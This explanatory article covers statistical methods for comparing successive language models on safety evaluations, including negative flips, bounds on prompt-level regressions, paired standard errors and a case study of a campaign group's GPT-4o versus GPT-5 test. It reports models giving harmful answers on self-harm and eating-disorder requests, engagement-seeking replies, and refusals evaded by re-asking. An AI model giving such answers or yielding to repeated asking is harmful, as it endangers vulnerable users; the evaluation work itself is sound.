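# Average and prompt-level change when comparing successive AI models on safety evaluations

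## What a before-and-after comparison of two models contains

Before developers replace a large language model with a newer version, they usually run both on the same test inputs and compare the scores. In safety tests, they check whether the new model refuses dangerous requests at least as well as the old one while still answering harmless ones. The result is usually a single number, the average change in score. This average can be positive even when the new model does worse on many individual inputs, because gains on other inputs can outweigh those losses.

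### Prompts, responses and grades

A safety evaluation uses a fixed list of prompts, which are test inputs worded identically for both models. A prompt might be a request for a poison recipe or a nurse's question about the signs of an overdose. The model writes a response, and a grader decides whether it passes or fails. A response to a harmful request passes if it does not fulfil the request, and a response to a harmless request passes if it answers properly. Testers need both kinds of request because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones despite being useless. The pass rate is the share of graded responses that pass across a set of prompts.

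Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report it published alongside the model, compares Opus 5 with several earlier models on harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Opus 5 did slightly worse on these than Opus 4.8, the model it upgrades, responding harmlessly to 96.34% of them against 97.46%. It did slightly better on benign requests from the same areas, wrongly refusing 0.09% against 0.35%. The overall rates alone don't show which subjects account for the decline on harmful requests. Anthropic attributed most of it to illegal substances and disordered eating, where the new model occasionally gave more practical detail than it should have.

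The grader may be a person or another language model that follows a written rubric. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had a model sort each response to a harmful request into refusal, partial help with warnings, or compliance. A pass-or-fail evaluation then needs a rule for whether partial help passes, and that rule affects the score. Graders also disagree. When Larsen gave about 35,000 responses to two grading models, they chose the same label for 89.1% of them, and they disagreed most often over whether a response was a refusal or partial help. A comparison of two models therefore means little unless the same grader scores both with the same rubric.

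### Why one prompt can pass and then fail

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the software draws one. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable one. At higher settings, two runs of the same model on the same prompt can draw different tokens at some step, after which one run may end in a refusal and the other in instructions.

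Temperature zero does not fully remove the variation. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the company Thinking Machines reports that it sent a model the same request for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. The answers varied because the server processes many users' requests together in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

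The effect is large enough to matter for safety prompts, at least in small models. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, a total of 20 times each across four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% did. Some of this variation came from the grader. One model gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts at temperature zero, but the grader gave mixed labels on nine of those prompts.

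One of Larsen's prompts, a request for a copyrighted passage, was run 20 times. The model refused ten times, gave a partial answer seven times and gave a full answer three times. Because its responses vary, we need to measure how often it passes the prompt. The pass probability is the chance that a model passes a given prompt if someone samples it again with the same settings and the same grader. Larsen's runs suggest a pass probability for this prompt, averaged over the four temperatures, of about 50% if partial help counts as a failure and about 85% if it counts as a pass. With p as the pass probability for the old model and q for the new one, a worsened prompt is one for which q is lower than p.

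Evaluators cannot observe p or q directly, but they can estimate them by repeated sampling. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model the same 2,000 exam questions ten times and used the share of correct answers to each question as the estimate. Most sciences lack this option. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a language model can answer the same question again independently, whereas a person cannot completely forget an earlier answer and a doctor cannot undo a treatment to try it again on the same patient.

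### The two-by-two table

Suppose a developer gives each of 1,000 harmful-request prompts once to the old model and once to the new one. Both models get the same prompts, so neither can score higher just because it got easier ones. Each prompt yields a pair of grades, one for each model, and there are four possible pairs.

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 860 | 40 | 900 |
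| Old model fails | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The totals give the pass rates, which are 900 of 1,000 (90%) for the old model and 920 of 1,000 (92%) for the new model. The average change is the new pass rate minus the old one, here 2 percentage points.

The names for the two cells in which the models differ come from work on image classifiers. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used "negative flip" for an item that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong, and "positive flip" for the reverse. In a safety evaluation, a negative flip is a prompt that the old model passes and the new one fails when each answers once. The table has 40 negative flips (4% of the prompts) and 60 positive flips (6%).

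The average change is the difference between these two shares. The new model's passes are 860 + 60 and the old model's are 860 + 40. Subtract one from the other and the 860 drops out, which leaves 60 − 40 = 20 prompts in 1,000. For any set of prompts that both models have answered once:

average change = share of positive flips − share of negative flips

Here the average change is 6% − 4% = 2 points. The 900 prompts on which the models received the same grade contribute nothing to it. The size of the average change places no simple limit on the number of negative flips, since more positive flips can offset them. Yan and colleagues give a toy example in which a new classifier cuts the error rate from 57% to 42% but still makes mistakes that the old one did not.

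Published flip rates do not all use the same denominator. Yan and colleagues divided by all items, which gives 4% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the items the old model got right, which gives 40 out of 900, or 4.4%.

### Three quantities that people confuse

The average change of 2 points means that the new model passes 2 more prompts per hundred than the old one across the whole set.

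For a prompt picked at random from the 1,000, the chance of improvement is 6%, the chance of deterioration is 4%, and the chance that the two grades agree is 90%. The 2-point gain is the difference between the first two figures, not the probability that a prompt improves. Someone who reads "up 2 points" as "2% of prompts got better" understates the improvements by a factor of three and misses the deteriorations altogether.

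Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives harmless response rates of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for Claude Opus 4, and concludes that the newer model "more reliably refuses" such requests. That conclusion is reasonable for the requests taken together, but the wording makes it easy to assume, mistakenly, that it also applies to each request.

Then there is the share of prompts whose pass probability actually rose, meaning those for which q is higher than p. The table does not show this, and no amount of rearranging its four cells will produce it. A flip is an event in one pair of runs. A rise from p to q is a lasting difference between the models. Take a single prompt and assume that the two models' runs are independent. The chance of a positive flip is the chance that the old model fails and the new one passes, (1 − p) × q. The chance of a negative flip is p × (1 − q). Subtract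 the second from the first and the result is q − p, so flips balance out correctly on average. Individually they mislead in both directions:

- If p and q are both 50%, nothing has changed, yet the prompt shows a negative flip a quarter of the time and a positive flip another quarter.
- If the pass probability falls from 90% to 80%, the prompt has worsened, yet 74% of the time the two grades agree, and 8% of the time the prompt appears to have improved.

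Some of the 40 negative flips in the example may therefore be prompts on which nothing changed, and some of the 860 double passes may be prompts that got worse. (Whether a split of 60 to 40 is itself more than luck is a matter for a significance test.)

### Three patterns behind the same gain

Cacioli observes that a 2-point gain is compatible with at least three different patterns of change: a small improvement everywhere, a large improvement on a few items, or improvements and deteriorations that nearly cancel. He compares this to a therapy trial in which the group improves significantly but only a minority of the patients do. In the running example, each of the following patterns would produce, on average over repeated runs, both the 2-point gain and the same four cell counts: 860, 40, 60 and 40.

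| Pattern | Pass probabilities, old model to new | Prompts that rose | Prompts that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt with room to improve gets slightly better | 800 prompts stay at 100%; 200 go from 50% to 60% | 200 | 0 |
| A few get much better | 820 stay at 100%; 160 stay at 50%; 20 go from 0% to 100% | 20 | 0 |
| Many get better and many get worse | 100 stay at 100%; 800 go from 100% to 95%; 100 go from 0% to 60% | 100 | 800 |

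In the first pattern, 200 prompts each have a 50% × 40% = 20% chance of a negative flip, which gives 40 expected negative flips even though no prompt has worsened. In the third, 800 prompts each have a 5% chance, which also gives 40, but here most of the set has worsened. The most obvious reading of the table, that 60 prompts improved, 40 worsened and the rest stayed the same, is also possible, but the table gives no particular reason to prefer it.

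Someone deciding whether to release the new model would want to know which pattern occurred. In the first, the 200 weak prompts are still weak, at 60%, but the new model is no more likely than the old one to comply with any harmful request in the set.

The second pattern also has no losses, but it is a weaker kind of progress because the whole gain comes from 20 prompts. If those prompts share some feature, such as a trick of phrasing that used to work every time, then the developer has fixed one weakness, and there is little reason to expect the same 2-point gain on a different set of requests. The model still complies with the 160 coin-toss prompts as often as before, so a person who wants a harmful answer can ask again. Larsen estimated that this takes a median of two attempts, counting only the pairings of a prompt and a model that had produced full compliance at least once.

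The third pattern is the worrying one because 800 of the 900 prompts that never failed before the update now fail one time in twenty. A user who tries one of those 800 prompts 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful response. The trade may still be a good one if the 800 prompts concern mild rudeness and the 100 improved prompts concern weapons. If it is the other way round, the developer has weakened a dependable refusal of the most dangerous requests, even though the pass rate has risen by 2 points.

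## Choosing the quantity, and what two published pass rates leave open

A developer who knew every prompt's exact pass probability under both models would still have to choose how to summarize the changes. The average change and the share of prompts with a lower pass probability under the newer model can lead to different conclusions about which model is better. Outsiders often see only two published pass rates, which determine the average change but leave the number of prompts that went from pass to fail largely undetermined.

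### When most prompts worsen and the average rises

Suppose 70% of the prompts each lose 5 points of pass probability under the new model and the other 30% each gain 20. The average change is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5 points. The new model passes more often overall, but it is worse on 70% of the prompts.

The average change suits someone who wants to know how many harmful responses the update will prevent, provided that users send requests in roughly the proportions of the test set and that one harmful response is about as bad as another. For every 1,000 such requests, the new model gives 25 fewer harmful responses. The share of worsened prompts measures how widespread the losses are, but not how large. A prompt that falls from 90% to 89% counts as much as one that falls from 90% to 10%, so a developer could sharply reduce the share by fixing only the small drops.

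The average loss is a useful compromise. It is the sum of the declines in pass probability divided by the total number of prompts, including those that did not decline. In this example, the average loss is 3.5 points and the average gain, calculated the same way, is 6 points. The average change is the gain minus the loss, or 2.5 points. A developer who reports both the loss and the gain shows how large the losses are without letting the gains cancel them.

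### Hand's reversal

The disagreement can also run the other way, with most prompts improving while the average falls. Take a set of three prompts:

| Prompt | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 69% | +19 points |
| B | 70% | 89% | +19 points |
| C | 90% | 50% | −40 points |
| Average | 70% | 69.3% | −0.7 points |

The new model is better on two of the three prompts, but its large loss on prompt C pulls the average down slightly.

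Suppose an analyst has the two columns of pass rates but no longer knows which prompt each rate belongs to. The analyst draws one old-model rate and one new-model rate at random and notes which is higher. Of the nine possible pairs, the old model's rate is higher in five, the new model's is higher in three, and one is a tie. The old model wins by this method, even though it does worse than the new model on most of the prompts.

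The Mann-Whitney measure, long used in statistics, is the probability that a random value from one group exceeds a random value from another, with a tie counted as half. For the new model here it is 3.5 out of 9, or 39%. The statistician David Hand described the reversal in *On Comparing Two Treatments* (1992), and later writers on the Mann-Whitney measure, including Michael Fay and colleagues in a 2018 article, call it Hand's paradox.

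The apparent paradox arises because the two numbers compare different things. Most of the nine pairs compare scores on different prompts, such as the new model's 50% on prompt C and the old model's 70% on prompt B. That pair doesn't show whether the new model handles either prompt better than the old one did. The phrase "the probability that the new model scores higher than the old one" could describe either the Mann-Whitney measure, which is 39% here, or the share of prompts that improved, which is 67%.

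The Mann-Whitney measure doesn't always agree with the average, either. Suppose every prompt starts with an 80% pass rate, then 70% of the prompts fall to 75% and the other 30% rise to 100%. The average again rises by 2.5 points, but a randomly chosen old-model rate is higher than a randomly chosen new-model rate 70% of the time.

With single pass-or-fail grades, the measure gives no information beyond the average change. In the running example, with pass rates of 90% and 92%, the probability that a random new grade is a pass and a random old grade is a fail is 92% × 10% = 9.2%. The probability of the reverse is 90% × 8% = 7.2%. The difference is 2 points, which is the average change. In the paired table, 4% of prompts went from pass to fail, so using the 7.2% as an estimate of that share would overstate it.

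### The fraction harmed in a medical trial

Medical statisticians face a harder version of this problem. A randomized trial assigns each patient by chance to either the new treatment or the old one, so the two groups are alike on average, and the difference between their recovery rates estimates the average effect. But each patient gets only one treatment, so nobody can tell which patients would have done better on the other.

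Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls the missing quantity the "fraction negatively affected", meaning the share of people who would have a good outcome under the old treatment and a bad one under the new. In his example, a website tests two designs, and half of the users shown each design click on something. The redesign might affect nobody, or it might affect everybody by making half of the users start clicking and the other half stop. Both possibilities fit the data, and a larger test would not distinguish them. Kallus proves that such data determine the fraction only in degenerate cases, where, within each group of similar people, at least one of the two options gives everyone the same outcome.

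Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, give an example with higher stakes. In one group of patients, a drug saves 80% and kills the other 20%, who would have lived without it. In another group, it saves 60% and makes no difference to the rest. On average, the drug raises survival by 60 percentage points in both groups. The trial results could also be identical. If half of the unaffected patients in the second group would live anyway and half would die anyway, survival in both groups is 20% without the drug and 80% with it. A doctor who saw only those two rates could not tell whether the drug had killed a fifth of the patients or none.

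### What two totals can establish

Two totals do rule out some possibilities. Write a for the old model's pass rate and b for the new model's. The share of prompts that went from pass to fail cannot exceed a, because only prompts that passed before can stop passing. Nor can it exceed 1 − b, because every such prompt is among the new model's failures. If the pass rate fell, the share must be at least as large as the fall. Together these limits are the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, which take their name from two mathematicians:

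the larger of a − b and 0 ≤ share that went from pass to fail ≤ the smaller of a and 1 − b

In the running example, a is 90% and b is 92%, so the share lies between 0% and 8%. The paired results fall in the middle of that range:

| | Pass under both | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Fail under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest negative flips | 900 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| The paired results | 860 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
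| Most negative flips | 820 | 80 | 100 | 0 |

When the average pass rate rises, the lower bound on the share of prompts that went from pass to fail is zero, as Wu and colleagues point out for treatments. The two pass rates alone therefore cannot prove that any prompt went from pass to fail.

The upper bound is more useful when both models pass almost everything. Anthropic's pass rates are 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 and 98.76% for Opus 4.1. If both models answered the same requests once each, at most 1.24% of the requests went from pass to fail. The pass rate fell from 97.46% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 96.34% for Opus 5, so on the same assumption, between 1.12% and 3.66% of the requests went from pass to fail.

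These bounds limit flips but put no comparable limit on worsened prompts. In a clinical trial, statisticians usually treat each patient's outcome under each treatment as fixed, so a patient who would recover under one treatment but die under the other counts as harmed by the second. A language model's responses to the same prompt can vary between runs, so a prompt can become less likely to pass without flipping in a given run. Pass rates of 90% and 92% allow at most 80 negative flips per 1,000 prompts in one run, but they are compatible with 800 worsened prompts.

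### Narrowing the range with subgroups

Pass rates for separate groups of prompts can tighten the bounds. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 prompts put the harmful request inside a role-play, the other 900 make it directly, and the developer publishes both models' pass rates for each group.

| Group | Old model passes | New model passes | Possible negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 plain requests | 880 | 860 | 20 to 40 |
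| 100 role-play requests | 20 | 60 | 0 to 20 |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 920 | 20 to 60 |

The analyst applies the bounds to each group and adds up the results, which narrows the range from 0–80 to 20–60. The lower end rises because at least 20 plain requests went from pass to fail, a change that is not visible in the overall 2-point gain. The upper end falls because the old model passed only 20 of the role-play requests, so no more than 20 of them could stop passing.

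Wu and colleagues trace this group-by-group calculation to 2013 work by Zhang and others. Kallus shows that the resulting bounds are the tightest the data allow, and extends them to partial changes, in which only some groups switch treatment. A developer could make such a change by sending plain requests to the old model and role-play requests to the new one. In this example, the combination would pass 880 + 60 = 940 prompts, more than either model alone, and would fail at most 20 prompts that the old model passed. Kallus cautions that even the best policy of this kind may harm some individuals, because it gives each group the option that is better on average for that group.

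Splitting the prompts into subgroups helps only if the pass rates differ between subgroups in certain ways. If one model had passed 90% of the prompts in every subgroup and the other 92%, the analyst would have learned nothing new from the split.

### Narrowing the range with an assumed correlation

Both ends of the Fréchet-Hoeffding range describe strange situations. At the upper end in the running example, the new model fixes all 100 of the old model's failures but fails 80 prompts that the old model passed. At the lower end, it fixes some prompts and fails none that the old model passed. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers can usually say something about how the two outcomes are related, and that even a rough statement narrows the range.

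They express that statement as a correlation, r, which is zero if the old model's grade on a prompt gives no clue to the new model's grade and positive if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. Given the two pass rates, the correlation fixes the share exactly:

share that went from pass to fail = a(1 − b) − r × √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

For the running example this comes to 7.2% − r × 8.1%. If r is zero, the expected number of negative flips is 72 in 1,000. An analyst who believes r lies between 0.2 and 0.6 gets a range of 23 to 56 negative flips. The lower end is above zero even though the pass rate rose, which cannot be established from the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds alone. The paired table, with its 40 negative flips, corresponds to a correlation of r = 0.39.

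The mildest assumption in use is that r is not negative. In medicine, the argument is that a patient's underlying health affects the outcome under either treatment. A similar argument is plausible for successive models, since a cleverly disguised request is likely to be difficult for both. The assumption's usefulness depends on the pass rates. For the drug with survival rates of 20% and 80%, it cuts the largest possible share of patients killed from 20% to 4%, but in the running example it cuts the largest possible number of negative flips only from 80 to 72.

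An analyst who guesses the correlation can easily choose a value that the pass rates rule out. With pass rates of 90% and 92%, for example, it must lie between about −0.10 and 0.88. Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander (2025) discuss the odds ratio as an alternative in *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials*. In the running example, the odds that the new model passes are 860 to 40 on prompts that the old model passed and 60 to 40 on prompts that it failed. The first odds are about 14 times the second, so the odds ratio is about 14. Any positive odds ratio is compatible with any pair of pass rates strictly between 0% and 100%, but this no longer holds once an analyst adds information about subgroups.

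One method for trials with many patient characteristics uses a single number to measure how far the truth departs from a reference case in which the two outcomes are independent among patients with the same measured characteristics. The analyst varies this number and reports how the answer changes. These methods show which conclusions hold across a range of assumptions, but they don't recover the missing pairs of outcomes, and the range has to come from outside the data.

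### What changes when both models answer the same prompt

Developers can avoid most of this difficulty by giving each prompt to both models, recording both grades and counting the negative flips. In the running example the count is 40, so no bound is necessary. Bounds are for readers who have only the totals, or for developers who no longer have access to the old model and kept no record of its answers to individual prompts.

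Repeated answers let the developer estimate p and q for each prompt. They also justify treating the two models' grades on the same prompt as independent. Medical researchers can rarely defend the equivalent assumption about a patient's two outcomes, which Ciocănea-Teodorescu and colleagues warn is unlikely to hold in general, even after accounting for measured characteristics, and impossible to check. Two models that answer separately come much closer to independence, because the random draws behind one model's answer don't influence those behind the other's. For a fixed prompt, the two grades should be independent unless something in the test setup links them. The expected share of negative flips is then the average of p × (1 − q) over all prompts, so the developer doesn't have to guess a correlation.

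The grades are still correlated across the whole set, because some prompts are harder than others for both models. Repeated sampling lets the developer estimate that correlation.

The gain is clearest in the three patterns that all produced the same table of 860, 40, 60 and 40:

| Pattern | Expected negative flips | Worsened prompts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 weak prompts improve slightly | 4% | 0% | 0 points |
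| 20 prompts improve greatly | 4% | 0% | 0 points |
| 800 prompts worsen slightly and 100 improve greatly | 4% | 80% | 4 points |

With enough repeated answers, the developer could in principle tell these patterns apart. They would still have to choose which quantity to act on, but would no longer have to infer it from assumptions about unseen outcomes.

### The Digital Hate test of GPT-4o and GPT-5

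A widely reported 2025 comparison shows how much two totals can leave unanswered. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with its predecessor, GPT-4o, in *The Illusion of AI Safety*. According to Rzeczpospolita's *„Iluzja bezpieczeństwa AI”. Naukowcy ujawniają niepokojące dane o ChatGPT-5* (2025), in late August researchers gave both models the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-4o gave 52 harmful responses (43%) and GPT-5 gave 63 (53%).

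The pass rate fell by about 9 percentage points, from 68 of 120 for GPT-4o to 57 of 120 for GPT-5. At least 11 prompts must have gone from an acceptable response to a harmful one, and at most 63 could have, since GPT-5 gave only 63 harmful responses. If 63 did, then GPT-5 gave acceptable responses to all 52 prompts on which GPT-4o had given harmful ones.

These possibilities differ in what they say about the update, and in how strong the evidence is that GPT-5 did worse at all. McNemar's test, which asks whether flips in the two directions are equally likely, gives very different p-values across the range. (A p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least this large if they were.)

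| Became harmful | Stopped being harmful | Correlation between the models' grades | McNemar's p-value (exact, two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.001 |
| 18 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 19 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 36 | 25 | about 0 | 0.20 |
| 63 | 52 | −0.92 | 0.35 |

The result is significant at the 0.05 level only if no more than 18 prompts became harmful. At 19, the p-value is 0.052. Staying at or below 18 requires a correlation (r) of about 0.6 or more between the two models' grades. If we assume only that the correlation is not negative, the possible number of prompts that became harmful narrows from 11–63 to roughly 11–36, and the evidence could still be strong or weak depending on where in that range the number falls.

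Press accounts give a few of the individual results. Landymore, in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, lists three requests that GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 answered: a fictional suicide note to parents, a list of common methods of self-harm, and advice on how to hide an eating disorder. These confirm that some prompts flipped in the harmful direction, but the totals already showed that at least 11 did. Examples of prompts that GPT-4o answered harmfully and GPT-5 did not would narrow the range, but the press accounts mention none. This omission is not evidence that there were none, because a campaign group and reporters covering a decline have little reason to list improvements.

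CCDH's explanation would favor the low end of the range. According to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025), CCDH blames "safe-completion", a method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 to replace outright refusals. Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, describes the method's aim as giving the most helpful answer possible within safety limits. If the change mainly turned refusals into partial answers, most flips should go from acceptable to harmful and few the other way. The 120 pairs of grades would test that prediction directly, but the two totals fit it no better than they fit a large reshuffling of which prompts fail.

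Totals sometimes show almost exactly how many prompts changed in each direction, as in another result from the same test. Rzeczpospolita reports that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 119 of 120 cases, compared with 11 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 must therefore have done so on 108 or 109 prompts where GPT-4o did not, and at most one prompt can have changed in the opposite direction.

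The 120 prompts may not have been 120 different requests. Patient Safety Learning, reposting a report by *The Guardian*, refers to "the same 120 prompts" for both models, which suggests that they were. But according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), notes from a presentation by CCDH's head of public affairs, the comparison used the same questions as the group's earlier ChatGPT study. That study had 60 prompts, according to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025). If the later test put each of the 60 questions to each model twice, the range of 11 to 63 applies to pairs of responses, and as few as six questions could account for the whole increase.

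The earlier study also gives reason to question the size of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Its researchers ran each of the 60 prompts 20 times and classed 53% of the 1,200 responses as harmful. The meeting notes identify the model only as "ChatGPT 4". If it was GPT-4o, and both studies used the same prompts and grading, then the harmful share for one model differed by about 10 points between the studies, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Different prompts or stricter grading could explain the 10-point difference just as well.

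OpenAI objected on other grounds, saying in a statement quoted by Landymore that the study did not reflect improvements made to ChatGPT in early October. It also said that the researchers had reached GPT-5 through the programming interface (API), which lacks some of the safeguards in the ChatGPT app. That limits what we can learn from the test about ChatGPT as people use it, but it doesn't affect how many of the 120 prompts changed. We could estimate that number far better if CCDH graded 20 answers to each prompt from both models, as in the earlier study's design, instead of single answers, and published the results for each prompt.

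## Collecting paired results and testing the average change

A developer with access to both models can record a pair of grades for every prompt, one for each model, which outsiders usually lack. These pairs measure the effect of the update only if nothing else differs between the two runs. The grades also vary by chance, so the developer has to test whether a gain such as 2 points on 1,000 prompts could easily be luck.

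### Running both models under the same conditions

Both models should get the same prompts, the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's request) and the same reasoning setting, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. The same grader should mark both sets of responses with the same rubric. If the new model gets an extra instruction to be careful, the comparison measures the effect of that instruction as well as the difference between the models.

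Models should be tested at the temperature users will get. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise. Setting it to zero can make results more repeatable, but a model that refuses a request 80% of the time in normal use may then refuse it every time, so the test would miss the harmful answers it gives in the other 20% of cases.

The developer should also rerun the old model instead of copying its score from an earlier report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.979 on requests for help with violent wrongdoing, meaning that 97.9% of its responses complied with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.940 in the same category and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.934. The new model is 4.5 percentage points worse than the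 old one if the developer uses the April score, but 0.6 points worse with the July score.

OpenAI warns in the July card that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its scores with those in older cards. The scores for earlier models also come from recent versions of those models, which may differ from the versions tested for older cards. Seven of GPT-5.5's eight category scores differ between the April and July cards, but all 24 scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking match to three decimal places. They match even in the hate category, which OpenAI describes in July as newly merged with harassment. Fresh runs would almost never reproduce 24 scores exactly, so OpenAI probably carried them over from April. If so, GPT-5.5 is the only earlier model in the July table that makes a fair baseline.

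A useful results file has one row per answer, with the prompt's identifier, the model version, the full response, the grade and the version of the grader. The full responses matter because graders make mistakes. When GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate in April, OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. A developer who has kept the responses can correct the rubric and regrade both models' answers without running the models again.

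### The standard error of a paired difference

The difference for each prompt is the new model's grade minus the old model's, where a pass is 1 and a fail is 0. In the running example, the difference is +1 for the 60 positive flips, −1 for the 40 negative flips and 0 for the other 900 prompts. The average of these differences is the 2-point gain.

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and its true value that chance alone would produce. Miller calculates it directly from the differences:

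standard error = √(variance of the differences ÷ number of prompts)

The variance is the average squared difference minus the square of the average difference, or 0.1 − 0.02² = 0.0996. Dividing this by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.00998, or 1.00 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured change, so it runs from 0.04 to 3.96 points. Intervals built this way contain the true change in about 95% of tests.

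Someone who knew only the two pass rates would have to treat the models as if they had answered different prompts. The standard error would then be

√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 1,000 + 0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 1,000) = 1.28 points

and the interval would run from about −0.5 to 4.5 points, which includes zero. Pairing helps because a hard prompt tends to lower both models' scores, and the subtraction cancels that shared effect. Without pairing, each model would need to answer about 1,640 prompts to give the same precision. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in noise and recommends that technical reports include the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

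### Noise from the answers and noise from the prompts

Wang separates two sources of chance variation. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Data noise arises because the test contains one set of prompts when another equally good set would have given a somewhat different score. Their variances add up:

total variance = prediction variance + data variance

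Data noise exists even if the models always give the same answers. Wang imagines two such models answering 100 true-or-false questions, one getting a random 50 right and the other a random 52. Each model's score would typically vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to another, so a lead of two means little.

Averaging several answers per prompt reduces prediction noise and leaves data noise as it was. Wang shows how much this can help on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half of them:

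| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

With both pairing and averaging, the same 164 problems can reveal a difference about a quarter as large as they could with neither. The two work well together because the same problems tend to be hard for similar models. Pairing cancels most of that shared difficulty, and most of what remains is prediction noise, which averaging reduces. Wang found that prediction noise was usually the larger part of the noise in paired comparisons. All of his data come from tests with correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so a safety team should measure how much of the noise in its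 own results is prediction noise.

The split can vary a great deal even when the two-by-two table stays the same. The three patterns of change that could lie behind the running example all have a standard error of 1.00 points when each model answers once, but they respond differently to repeated answers:

| Pattern | Prediction noise | Data noise | Standard error with ten answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
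| 200 weak prompts improve slightly | 0.99 points | 0.13 points | 0.34 points |
| 20 prompts improve greatly | 0.89 points | 0.44 points | 0.53 points |
| 800 prompts worsen slightly and 100 improve greatly | 0.79 points | 0.61 points | 0.66 points |

With ten answers per prompt from each model, a 2-point gain is at least three standard errors from zero in every pattern. The extra answers help least in the last pattern because the update's effect varies so much from prompt to prompt. More answers to the same prompts cannot show how the models would have done on a new set.

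The benefit of extra answers also shrinks quickly. In one of Miller's examples, a single model's chance of passing each question is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of its score by a third, four cut it by half, and more answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds. He uses a similar example to show another problem with temperature zero. Each question becomes a certain pass or a certain fail, which removes the prediction noise but triples the data variance, which repeated answers cannot reduce.

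Only prediction noise matters if the developer just wants to know whether the new model resists a fixed list of known attacks. A developer who wants to generalize to the requests that users will send needs to account for total noise.

### Prompts that come in groups

The formula above assumes that each prompt provides separate evidence. Safety sets often break that assumption, for example by including the same harmful request in several languages or role-plays. If the new model handles that request worse than the old model did, it may fail on every version.

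Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. To calculate them, the analyst adds up the deviations from the average difference within each group of related prompts, squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of prompts. The result is close to that of the ordinary formula when prompts in a group move independently, because their deviations tend to cancel, but it grows when the prompts move together and their deviations add up.

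The correction can be large. Miller found that it raised the standard error of a single model's score on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, from the ordinary formula's 0.44 points to 1.34. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in many languages, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62.

Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the running example are 200 requests in five wordings each, and all five wordings of a request always change in the same way. Then 12 requests improved and 8 worsened. The average gain is still 2 points, but the standard error rises from 1.00 to 2.23 points and the interval widens to −2.4 to 6.4, so the result that looked borderline is now very weak evidence.

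Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group, so an analyst who collects ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts has a sample size of 1,000, not 10,000. The simplest way to account for this is to average each model's answers to each prompt and apply the paired formula to the averages.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the models received different grades. If the update had no average effect, each flip would be like the toss of a fair coin, equally likely to be positive or negative. In the running example, 40 of the 100 flips are negative. The probability of 40 or fewer negative flips would then be 2.8%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.057.

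The test's p-value is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, although the 95% interval of 0.04 to 3.96 points just excludes zero. The two methods use the same data and almost the same variance. Their results differ mainly because the interval replaces the coin-toss probabilities with a smooth bell curve, which gives a p-value of 0.045.

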